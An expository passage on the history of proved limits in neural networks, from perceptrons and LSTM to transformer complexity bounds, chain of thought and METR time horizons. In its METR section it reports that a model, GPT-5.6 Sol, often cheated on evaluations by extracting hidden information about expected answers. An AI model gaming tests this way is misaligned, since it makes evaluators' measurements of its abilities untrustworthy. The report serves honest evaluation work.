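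Parity and connectedness are both easy for ordinary programs to compute. To test connectedness, a program can mark one active point, keep marking the active neighbours of marked points until there are none left to mark, and then check whether any active point is unmarked. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either, and that Rosenblatt wanted to approximate human perception. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of seeing, but it does not support the expectation that the perceptron would become a general learning machine.

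### The conjecture about more layers

Researchers already knew how to get around the XOR problem. Olazaran describes a network with one hidden unit, which receives both inputs with weight 1 and turns on when their sum exceeds 1.5. The output unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit's output with weight −2, and turns on when the total exceeds 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output | Answer |
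|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit replaces the order-2 partial function, but training could in principle set its weights. A deep enough network can handle longer strings without any unit that takes every bit as input. A tree of these small networks can combine bits two at a time, then combine the results two at a time, and so on. Nine rounds are enough for all 400 points of Rosenblatt's retina. So the limit came from combining local evidence in a single step, not from locality alone.

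The field lacked a way to train the hidden units. The output of a threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no information about how to change the weights. Rosenblatt's correction rule requires the correct output for each unit, and nobody knew how to determine that for a hidden unit.

Minsky and Papert devoted little more than a paragraph to whether the perceptron's virtues would carry over to machines with more layers. They reported "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called explaining or rejecting this judgement an important research problem. They allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for such machines, or a deep reason why none exists. They went further in a 1971 report to funding agencies, writing that virtually nothing was known about what a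 network with a hidden layer could compute, but adding, "We believe that it can do little more than can a low order perceptron."

Taken literally, that belief was wrong even for parity, which a network with *n* hidden units can compute. The first unit turns on when at least one bit is on, the second when at least two are, and so on. The output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 when an odd number of bits are on and 0 when an even number are.

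The results on parity and connectedness were theorems with stated assumptions, but the claim that multilayer machines would be sterile was about learnability and had not been proved. Minsky and Papert knew the subject extremely well, and they labelled this claim as a guess.

### How the book was received

According to the popular account, the book ended research on neural networks. The notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, for example, say that the field lost more than a decade because people drew false conclusions from the theorems. In a 1988 essay, available as Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert retold the story as a fairy tale. He and Minsky play the huntsman sent to kill Snow White, while two sister sciences compete for the money of "Lord DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency.

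Olazaran shows that the decline began earlier. By the mid-1960s, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had failed to train multilayer networks and moved on to signal processing, where its methods worked well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966, and turned to a robotics project based on symbolic programs. Rosenblatt kept working, but he could not get the large grants he wanted. Minsky had also been making many of the book's points at conferences since the late 1950s, so some of the harm these arguments did to the field came before 1969.

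When the book appeared, few people were left to answer it. Widrow considered the proofs good mathematics, but told Olazaran that they were "pretty much irrelevant" because his own machines had been much more complicated. Block similarly wrote in his review that Rosenblatt's side had regarded the simple perceptron as "a temporary handhold", while the book treated it as the final structure. Block was right that the capabilities of more complex perceptrons were still mostly unexplored, but he had no method for training them. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

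Readers took the book to show that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, whose proponents needed to justify it as the right approach and had the funding to do so. Olazaran also argues that nothing in the criticism was intrinsically compelling. This seems right about the paragraph on multilayer machines but not about the theorems, which anyone who accepted the definitions had to accept. People could still reasonably dispute whether the definitions captured the machines that mattered.

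### Backpropagation and the edition of 1988

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden units. Others had worked out the method earlier, but this publication made it widely known. Backpropagation required a small change to the architecture, replacing the jump in each unit with a smooth curve so that every weight had a useful derivative. Olazaran recounts that Rumelhart and his colleagues said they had answered the challenge of 1969 and that the pessimism about multilayer machines was "misplaced".

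Their evidence included the old test cases, XOR and parity. A network with one hidden unit learned XOR after 558 passes through the four possible inputs. Another, with four hidden units, learned parity on four bits after 2,825 passes through the 16 possible inputs. Soon afterwards, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text. After training on 1,024 words, it reached 95 per cent accuracy on those words and 78 per cent on further text from the same speaker.

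Minsky and Papert answered in a new edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988. According to the reading notes *reading perceptron book*, it reprints the corrected text of 1972 and adds a prologue and an epilogue, because they felt that people had missed the lesson and history was repeating itself. They said nobody could tell whether 45,200 presentations for four bits was a good result or a bad one without knowing why the procedure needed so many. In their view, gradient descent was the old method of hill-climbing, which works on small problems but gets worse on large ones. They also claimed that multilayer networks would be no better than perceptrons at recognising connectedness.

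The complaint about parity was sound, because gradient descent does have trouble learning parity on long strings. The claim about connectedness is false if it is about what networks can express. A short program can test connectedness quickly, so for any fixed retina, a network of moderate size can too. The prediction that hill-climbing would fail on large problems was no more accurate than similar fears about local minima.

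Part of the disagreement was about how much computation was acceptable. Minsky told Olazaran that "efficiently" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, and that a million trials was "not so bad" by the time of their interview. Improvements in hardware had changed what counted as efficient, without any new proof. A judgement that a method is too slow should therefore state when it was made and how much computation it assumes.

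Bottou (2017), who wrote the foreword to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, would ask what Minsky and Papert understood that the researchers of the 1960s and 1980s lacked, and that deep learning probably still lacks. He thinks whether the book killed research on perceptrons is the wrong question. One possible answer to his own question is in the 1988 epilogue, where Minsky and Papert call for an account of which learning processes work on which classes of problems. Backpropagation made many more networks trainable, but it did not supply that account.

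### Why recurrent networks forget

Backpropagation also works on recurrent networks. Copying the network once for each step of the sequence turns it into a very deep feedforward network with the same weights in every layer. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule from the last step back to the first.

Take a recurrent network with a single unit and no other memory. Its state at step *t* is

*s*(*t*) = *f*(*w* × *s*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*)),

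where *x*(*t*) is the input, *w* is a weight and *f* is a smooth squashing function. If the previous state rises slightly, the present one changes by *w* times the slope of *f* at that point. Over 100 steps, the chain rule multiplies 100 such factors together:

effect of *s*(0) on *s*(100) = (*w* × slope at step 1) × (*w* × slope at step 2) × … × (*w* × slope at step 100).

If each of the 100 factors is 0.9, the product is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, which is called a vanishing gradient. If each is 1.1, the product is nearly 14,000, an exploding gradient. With many units the factors are matrices, but if each one shrinks every change by at least a tenth, their product still shrinks it to at most 0.9¹⁰⁰ of its original size. Sepp Hochreiter worked this out in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich.

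A larger learning rate does not make up for a vanishing gradient. The network uses the same weight at every step, so the weight's gradient is a sum of contributions from all the steps. When the factor is 0.9, the contribution from 100 steps back is 0.00003 times as large as the one from the latest step. A larger learning rate scales both equally, so recent steps still determine almost the entire update. An exploding gradient is easier to deal with, because a programmer can cap the size of each update.

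### Storing a bit and learning to store it

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that choosing weights to keep the factors close to 1 conflicts with something else we want from a memory. They required a network to store a bit for an arbitrary time, protect it against noise in the input, and learn to do so in a reasonable time.

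Suppose the squashing function is the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps the state between −1 and 1, and *w* is 2. Without input, the state then settles at either 0.96 or −0.96, so these two resting points can store one bit. The bit is safe from small amounts of noise because the factor near either point is only about 0.17, which means each step shrinks a disturbance to about a sixth of its size.

But the same factor multiplies the gradient. After ten steps, a small early change alters the present state by only about 0.00000002 times its size. Gradient descent adjusts the network according to how small early changes would have altered the result, and this memory works by cancelling small changes. If the factor is larger than 1, the gradient doesn't vanish, but noise grows until it can flip the bit.

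Bengio, Simard and Frasconi proved more generally that if a recurrent network holds information by settling into stable states that resist noise, the gradient through those states shrinks exponentially with time. They also trained networks on a minimal task in which the first few inputs determine the class of a sequence and the rest are noise. Training succeeded less often as the sequences grew longer.

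This is a learnability limit, because weights that store a bit exist and are easy to write down. The proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests, since it covers only gradient descent on networks that store information in a particular way. It leaves open whether gradient descent can train a network that stores information differently. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi mostly looked for alternatives to gradient descent, such as simulated annealing, which tries random changes and gradually becomes more selective about keeping them.

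### The LSTM cell

Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber kept gradient descent and changed the architecture. In *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997) they introduced a memory cell, now known as LSTM, whose content *c* changes by addition:

*c*(*t*) = *c*(*t* − 1) + *i*(*t*) × *g*(*t*).

Here *g*(*t*) is the new information, and *i*(*t*) is the input gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes. A second gate controls when the rest of the network can read the cell. Along the direct path from *c*(*t* − 1) to *c*(*t*), the gradient is multiplied by exactly 1 at each step, so it can travel back through a thousand steps without shrinking.

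The 1994 theorem assumes that a network protects its bit by damping noise after it arrives. It does not apply to the cell, which has no stable state that pulls it back after a disturbance, so any error introduced directly into its content would stay there. Instead, the input gate keeps noise out, because the inputs hardly affect the cell when *i*(*t*) is close to 0. This works well on a digital computer, where disturbances come from the data and not from the memory itself.

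Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that LSTM could learn across gaps of more than 1,000 steps. In one experiment, the network had to recall a symbol from the start of a sequence after a long run of random distractors. It needed about 30,000 training sequences for a gap of 50 steps and about 49,000 for a gap of 1,000, so a gap twenty times as long required less than twice as much training. In another, it had to add two marked numbers in a long stream of unmarked ones, and it succeeded even when at least 500 steps separated the relevant inputs from the answer.

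They cautioned that for several published tasks, including some from the 1994 paper, choosing weights at random until a network worked was faster than the proposed training methods. Good weights for those tasks were evidently common, but the gradient did not lead to them.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used a version of LSTM that cut off the gradient on all long paths except the one through the cells. They expected this version to have trouble with a delayed XOR, in which the answer is the XOR of two inputs far apart in a noisy sequence. Storing only one of the inputs does not reduce the error, so training does not push the network to learn half of the task first. Unlike a single-layer perceptron, the network could represent XOR, but it would have difficulty learning it.

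In *Learning to Forget* (2000), Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins later let the network multiply *c*(*t* − 1) by a forget gate, so that a cell could clear itself between one stretch of text and the next. The gate's value is now the factor on the direct path. If it stays at 0.9, the gradient after 100 steps is again 0.00003 of its original size. The network can learn to hold the gate close to 1 when it needs to retain information, but Hochreiter's analysis of the product still applies.

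### A shorter path

Attention dealt with the problem in another way. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) started from a translation system in which one recurrent network encoded a sentence as a fixed-length list of numbers and another wrote the translation from that list. This system did worse on long sentences. They kept the first network's state for every word and let the second network take a weighted mixture of those states at each step, much as in the attention program shown earlier.

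If a word has a weight of 0.3 in the mixture, a small change in its stored state changes the mixture by 0.3 times as much, whether the word is five positions away or five hundred. The gradient is multiplied by one factor instead of one factor for each step. If the weight is spread evenly over 1,000 words, each word still gets a thousandth, which is far more than 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰. The version trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline on sentences of 50 words or more.

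Bengio helped prove the difficulty in 1994 and helped get around it twenty years later. The 1994 proof still holds, because attention drops the requirement that a single state carry everything forward. Instead, the network has to keep the state for every word and compare each new position with all of them, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

### What the proofs were good for

Nobody found a mistake in either proof. Parity still has order *n*, and a recurrent network that protects its memory by damping noise still has a vanishing gradient. Engineers instead built networks that the theorems did not cover, by adding trainable layers to perceptrons and changing how recurrent networks carry information through time.

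People were wrong to treat the networks covered by each proof as a fair sample of all networks. The proofs give little support for that, since each identifies the feature that causes the limitation. The parity argument fails once hidden units can combine the results of other units, and the gradient argument fails when a factor of 1 does not expose the memory to noise. Hochreiter's analysis led to LSTM within six years. Multilayer training took seventeen years after 1969 to catch on, largely because the parity theorem showed which units were missing but not how to train them.

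Two successes can't show that every proved limit can be avoided. Both theorems concerned particular families of architectures, and both were chosen here because their later history is known. A bound on gradient descent in every architecture would be much harder to escape by adding a layer or a gate. New designs can also have new limits. Attention connects distant words directly, which made it possible to omit the recurrent loop in the transformer, but a network without a loop has only a fixed number of layers in which to compute each output.

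## Transformers and problems that need many steps

Each layer of a transformer updates every position in the text at once, first with attention and then with a small feedforward network. A transformer with 32 layers that reads 1,000 tokens computes its output at the last position after 32 rounds of updating. With 2,000 tokens, each round takes more arithmetic, but there are still 32 rounds. A recurrent network would take 1,000 steps for the first text and 2,000 for the second.

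The fixed number of rounds lets transformers train quickly on chips that do many calculations in parallel. It also suggests a limit, because a problem may require a long series of steps that each depend on the last. Since 2019, theorists have proved such limits, and engineers have found several ways around them.

### Five objects and a list of swaps

Five objects lie in a row. Someone reads out a list of swaps, each of which exchanges the objects in two places, and then asks for the final order.

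| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| places 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| places 1 and 2 | C B A D E |

The sequence of swaps matters, since making the first two in the opposite order would have given C A B D E instead of B C A D E. A person would keep the current order in mind and update it after each swap. A recurrent network can do the same, since there are only 120 possible orders.

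*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the term *state tracking* for tasks of this kind, in which a system starts from a known state and must work out the state after a list of actions. Examples include following a chess game from a list of moves and predicting a variable's value after many lines of code.

With two objects, the task is just parity. The final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd, so the swaps can be counted instead of followed one by one. Three and four objects also have shortcuts that use a fixed number of rounds of counting, though they are less obvious. Five is the smallest number with no known shortcut. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

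### Circuits of fixed depth

A circuit here is a network of gates without loops. Each gate takes in some bits and outputs one bit. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1, much like one of Rosenblatt's units with equal weights. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, a problem whose inputs can be any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length.

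TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by a family of threshold circuits, one for each input length, if all the circuits have the same depth and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Parity is in TC⁰ because the network described earlier has the same depth for every length and needs only one hidden unit for each possible count. Multiplying and sorting numbers are also in TC⁰.

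In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a log-precision transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, whatever its weights. Log precision means that when the network reads *n* tokens, each number inside it has at most a constant times log *n* bits. For a million tokens, log *n* is about 20, so a single number can store a position in the text but not the whole text. Earlier proofs that transformers can imitate any computer allowed unlimited precision, which lets a single number store the whole text.

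In the proof, attention and feedforward layers do arithmetic on short numbers, which threshold circuits of fixed depth can also do. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so stacking the circuits for all of them gives another circuit of fixed depth. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightened the result and restated it in terms of logic, showing that any such transformer is equivalent to a formula with quantifiers for "all positions", "some position" and "a majority of positions".

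Concluding that a transformer fails at a particular task also requires knowing that the task lies outside TC⁰, and for this the proofs rely on conjectures. A problem is *complete* for a class if every other problem in the class can be converted into it by a simple procedure. If a log-precision transformer could solve one complete problem exactly, every problem in the class would be in TC⁰.

| Problem | Complete for | A transformer that answers at once fails if |
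|---|---|---|
| Tracking swaps of five objects | NC¹ | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Finding whether a path exists in a network of one-way streets | NL | TC⁰ ≠ NL |
| Solving a system of linear equations | P | TC⁰ ≠ P |

NL is the class of problems that a machine with very little memory can solve if it may guess, and P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Theorists widely believe that all three inequalities hold, but nobody has proved any of them. The limits on perceptrons did not depend on unproved assumptions like these.

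Merrill and Sabharwal stated two more restrictions on their result. It concerns exact solutions for sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer might handle every input of practical length. It also doesn't apply if the network can read its own earlier output before it answers, which is how people now use language models.

They also speculated that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, a rule they called the *parallelism tradeoff*. Since training at a massive scale requires parallelism, this would be a weakness of scaling itself. Unlike the theorem, the speculation covers networks that nobody has designed yet, so researchers can test it on later architectures.

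### Parity again

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) studied whether transformers can compute parity. He proved one result for hard attention and a weaker one for the soft attention that real transformers use.

With hard attention, each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that a small share of the input bits, say a tenth, can be fixed so that they attract the attention of nearly every head. The output then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. But flipping any bit changes the parity, so the transformer must get some long strings wrong. The argument makes no assumption about the size of the weights or the functions that the layers compute. It resembles Minsky and Papert's argument about order, except that here the heads could in principle read any position,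 and the fixed bits prevent them from doing so.

Soft attention mixes all the positions, and Hahn showed that changing one symbol in a string of length *n* changes the final result by at most a constant divided by *n*. As strings get longer, an odd string and an even one that differ in a single bit therefore produce nearly the same output, and the network's confidence in either answer approaches 50 per cent. The network may still be right every time, because an answer with a probability of 50.001 per cent is the more probable one. Hahn noted that proving a comparably strong limit on accuracy with soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

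Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then wrote down a transformer with two layers that computes parity for strings of any length. Given the string 10110, it works as follows:

1. The first attention layer averages over all positions, which gives the number of ones as a fraction of the length.
2. A feedforward network compares this fraction with the number of each position, also expressed as a fraction of the length, and marks the position where the two agree. With three ones, this is position 3.
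3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. Subtracting one head's result from the other's gives a positive number if the marked position is odd.

Chiang and Cholak ran the network on random strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no mistakes. The network avoids Hahn's first result by averaging, which hard attention cannot do, but the second still applies. For an input length of 100, with a free constant in the construction set to 1, the network gives the right answer a probability of about 50.004 per cent.

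Layer normalisation, which nearly all transformers contain, can remove this weakness too. It rescales a list of numbers so that their spread is always the same. If the output is 0.00015, the output and its negative, (0.00015, −0.00015), become (1, −1), and the network can then be as confident as one likes. Hahn's second result assumes that a small change in a component's input causes only a proportionally small change in its output. Exact rescaling violates this assumption, because the result jumps from −1 to 1 when a tiny negative number becomes a tiny positive one. Software usually adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and Chiang and Cholak's network then lost confidence on longer strings again, though more slowly.

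Chiang and Cholak wrote weights by hand that let a transformer compute parity, but the transformers they trained on parity failed to learn it.

### Writing the steps down

A language model can write intermediate steps and read them back before it answers, which is called a *chain of thought*. In the swap task, the model can write the current order after every swap. Each new order depends only on the previous order and the next swap, so a fixed number of layers is enough to produce it. For 1,000 swaps the model writes 1,000 orders, and this text serves as the state that a transformer otherwise lacks.

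*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much chain of thought helps depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length *n*.

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most what an ordinary program can do with memory proportional to log *n* |
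| Proportional to *n* | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking swaps |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic chain has about ten steps. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem that such a chain helps solve. A linear chain lets a transformer solve problems that it cannot solve by answering at once, provided that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. With polynomially many steps, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that with no bound on the chain, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

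In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, writing one token for each step the machine takes. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, so the transformer must determine which symbol is currently at the machine's position. It adds up all the moves recorded so far to find that position, then uses attention to look up the last time the machine was there. For this construction, Merrill and Sabharwal had to assume idealised attention and a slightly unusual form of normalisation, but their upper bounds also hold for ordinary designs.

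These theorems are about what transformers can express, not what they learn in training, but experiments on swaps and similar tasks agree with them quite well. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) derives limits on how well any transformer can do without the content of its chain, and compares them with small transformers trained from scratch. With a chain, the transformers were right at every input length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased it. Models trained to answer without a chain dropped to the predicted ceiling once the input was too long for their depth. Larger open-weight reasoning models, given the same problem in words, also needed their chains.

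The 2022 limit still applies to transformers that answer at once, but hardly anyone now relies on them for long calculations. Instead, users let the model run more times before it answers, without changing its layers.

### Do errors compound?

A long chain gives a model more opportunities to make mistakes. LeCun has based a general argument against language models on this. In slides for a seminar at New York University, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes, he supposed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. If errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

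P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* = 0.01, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability 0.99ⁿ. This is about 50 per cent for 69 tokens, 37 per cent for 100 tokens, and 0.004 per cent, or one in 23,000, for 1,000 tokens.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula sets no maximum length unless *e* has a minimum. To have an even chance of reaching 1,000 tokens, a model needs an *e* of about 0.0007, and each halving of *e* doubles that length. In a thread reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can reduce *e* but maintains that it cannot remove the problem. Even if he is right, we can't tell from the formula alone whether models will fail at 1,000 tokens or at a billion.

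The assumptions are a bigger problem. LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). The argument also requires errors to be unrecoverable, as Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. A participant in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that a model can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of being wrong can rise and then fall.

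A small change to LeCun's model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a correct chain goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, as before, but that a chain which has gone wrong gets back on track with probability 0.1 at each step. In the long run, as many chains go wrong as recover. If *p* is the share of chains that are right, then

0.01 × *p* = 0.1 × (1 − *p*),

so *p* is about 91 per cent. That holds after 100 steps and also after 1,000, where LeCun's formula gives almost zero. The recovery rate of 0.1 is made up, of course. What it shows is that the answer depends on how often models catch their own errors, which only measurement can establish.

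### What the time horizons measure

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how success falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of its success rate against task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The same curve also gives an 80% horizon.

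If errors were independent and equally likely in every minute of a task, the probability of success would halve with each additional 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because 0.5 to the power 0.32 is 0.8. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, which make the comparison possible:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant error rate | 80% horizon in METR's data (95% interval) |
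|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

All three models have shorter 80% horizons than a constant error rate would imply. They fail more often on short tasks than that rate predicts, and the fitted curve implies that they succeed more often on long ones. But the comparison is weak, because the intervals around the 50% horizons are wide and, as METR (2026) warned in its January notes on limitations, the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so a change in success on the hardest tasks can shift the estimate for the easier ones.

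Repeated attempts at the same task are better evidence. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on only about one task in 64. So failure depends largely on the task and rather little on chance. This is hard to reconcile with a single error rate per step across all tasks, though errors could still be independent within a task if the rate varied a lot between tasks.

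The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of how many steps it needs. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, and rises almost steadily outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

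The growth of the horizons is stronger evidence against LeCun's conclusion than the shape of the curve. METR's January notes put the increase at about sixfold in nine months. When it released a larger set of tasks that month, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If each model has a constant error rate, that rate has fallen exponentially over time, even though the models still wrote one token at a time.

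Estimates of current horizons are much less certain. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and quoted METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used until autumn 2026. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

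In its January notes, METR also warns against treating the horizons as a measure of general ability. The horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. A 50% horizon of several hours doesn't mean that one can automate all shorter tasks, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty, and it does not have them.

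*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of those evaluations useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally that time horizons in real work are far shorter than METR's, and that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

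These findings fit the idea that recovery from errors matters. A model can run the code it writes to see whether it works, but it has no such test for a research plan. LeCun's formula may be more accurate for tasks where nothing reveals a mistake. But METR did not measure recovery rates, and there are other possible explanations. One is that models are easier to train on tasks that a computer can grade.

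### Other ways to get more steps

A chain of thought is slow because the model has to produce each token before it can start on the next. Designers have therefore tried to build more sequential computation into the architecture.

State-space models bring back recurrence. They update a state at each token, but the new state is only a weighted sum of the old state and the input, with no non-linear function in between, so all the updates can be computed in parallel. William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2024 that the common versions are also confined to TC⁰, as expected from the parallelism tradeoff. They therefore cannot track five objects either, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. These models had looked like a remedy for the transformer's fixed depth because they carry a state forward.

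The cause is easiest to see in versions where each update multiplies every entry of the state by its own factor. Multiplying by 0.5 and 0.8 gives the same result in either order. The product therefore doesn't record the order of the updates, but with five objects that order is essential.

In many of these models the factors also lay between 0 and 1, which rules out even a task as simple as parity, deciding whether the number of ones in an input is odd or even. Riccardo Grazzi, Julien Siems and colleagues showed in 2024 that allowing negative factors makes parity possible. The model can start with a state of 1 and multiply it by −1 for each 1 in the input and by 1 for each 0. After 10110, the state has changed sign three times and is −1, so the number of ones is odd.

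The same idea works for swaps if an update can mix the entries of the state. When an update only multiplies a list of numbers by some factor, that factor is an *eigenvalue* of the update. Swapping two entries turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), which is −1 times the original, so a swap has an eigenvalue of −1. A model whose updates must have eigenvalues between 0 and 1 therefore cannot make a swap in one update. If the model also allows −1, it can follow the five objects exactly, with one update per swap.

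Such a model can still be trained in parallel, because the hardware can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This takes a number of rounds proportional to log *n*, whereas TC⁰ allows only a fixed number, but parallel hardware handles the few extra rounds well. The parallelism tradeoff therefore holds for architectures of constant depth but overstates the limits of parallel architectures in general.

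A transformer can use the same trick if its depth can grow with the input. Each position starts with one swap. In the first round, each position combines its swap with its neighbour's, and in the next round it combines pairs. After ten rounds, a single position holds the combined effect of 1,024 swaps. Any combination of swaps is one of 120 rearrangements, so each round needs only a lookup in a table with 120 × 120 entries. The asymptotic limit therefore need not matter much in practice. If a round takes two layers, an ordinary transformer with 60 layers could in principle track about a billion swaps, though training might never produce such weights.

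In a *looped* transformer, the same layers run several times before the model writes a token, so the depth can vary without adding parameters. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites results showing that looping is strictly more powerful than a chain of thought when both may use only about log *n* rounds. A loop updates every position in each round, while a chain adds just one token.

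Padding means adding meaningless tokens to the input. The model can use their positions as working space, but it gets no more rounds of computation. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that padding lets these transformers compute more, and that a log-precision transformer with polynomially many padding tokens can compute everything in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound rules out anything beyond TC⁰.

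Padding also helps some models in use. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, reports tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer without writing any reasoning. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 77 per cent to about 89 per cent when the testers added 500 counting tokens to the question. Astra also did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on tasks that seem to need several steps in a row. It was right every time when it had to follow a chain of up to ten lookups, while GPT-5.5 scored 63 per cent on the same benchmark.

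The post puts Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The new figure is rough because Astra scored near the top of what their tests could measure. To get it, they had to add ten imaginary sets of harder tasks and assume that Astra would fail them all. Without these, the fitted value was 2.5 hours. Even so, fixed depth evidently left far more room for improvement than they had expected.

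### Lower bounds that still stand

Some results about transformers don't rely on unproved conjectures. In 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved one for multi-layer transformers that read text from left to right, as language models do. The task is a chain of lookups, in which the answer from one table is the key to the next. A transformer with *L* layers can carry out *L* lookups in a row only if its width, the number of values it stores at each position, grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the input's length. With one more layer, a vastly smaller width is enough. The proof is based on how much information can pass between positions in each layer, so the result would hold even if TC⁰ equalled NC¹.

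This is a limit on what a network of a given depth can express, and designers can get round it by adding a layer. They can also let the model write the intermediate answers, which makes the task exponentially easier, according to the same proof. Astra's ten lookups don't contradict the result, since it allows a deep enough network to do many lookups in one pass.

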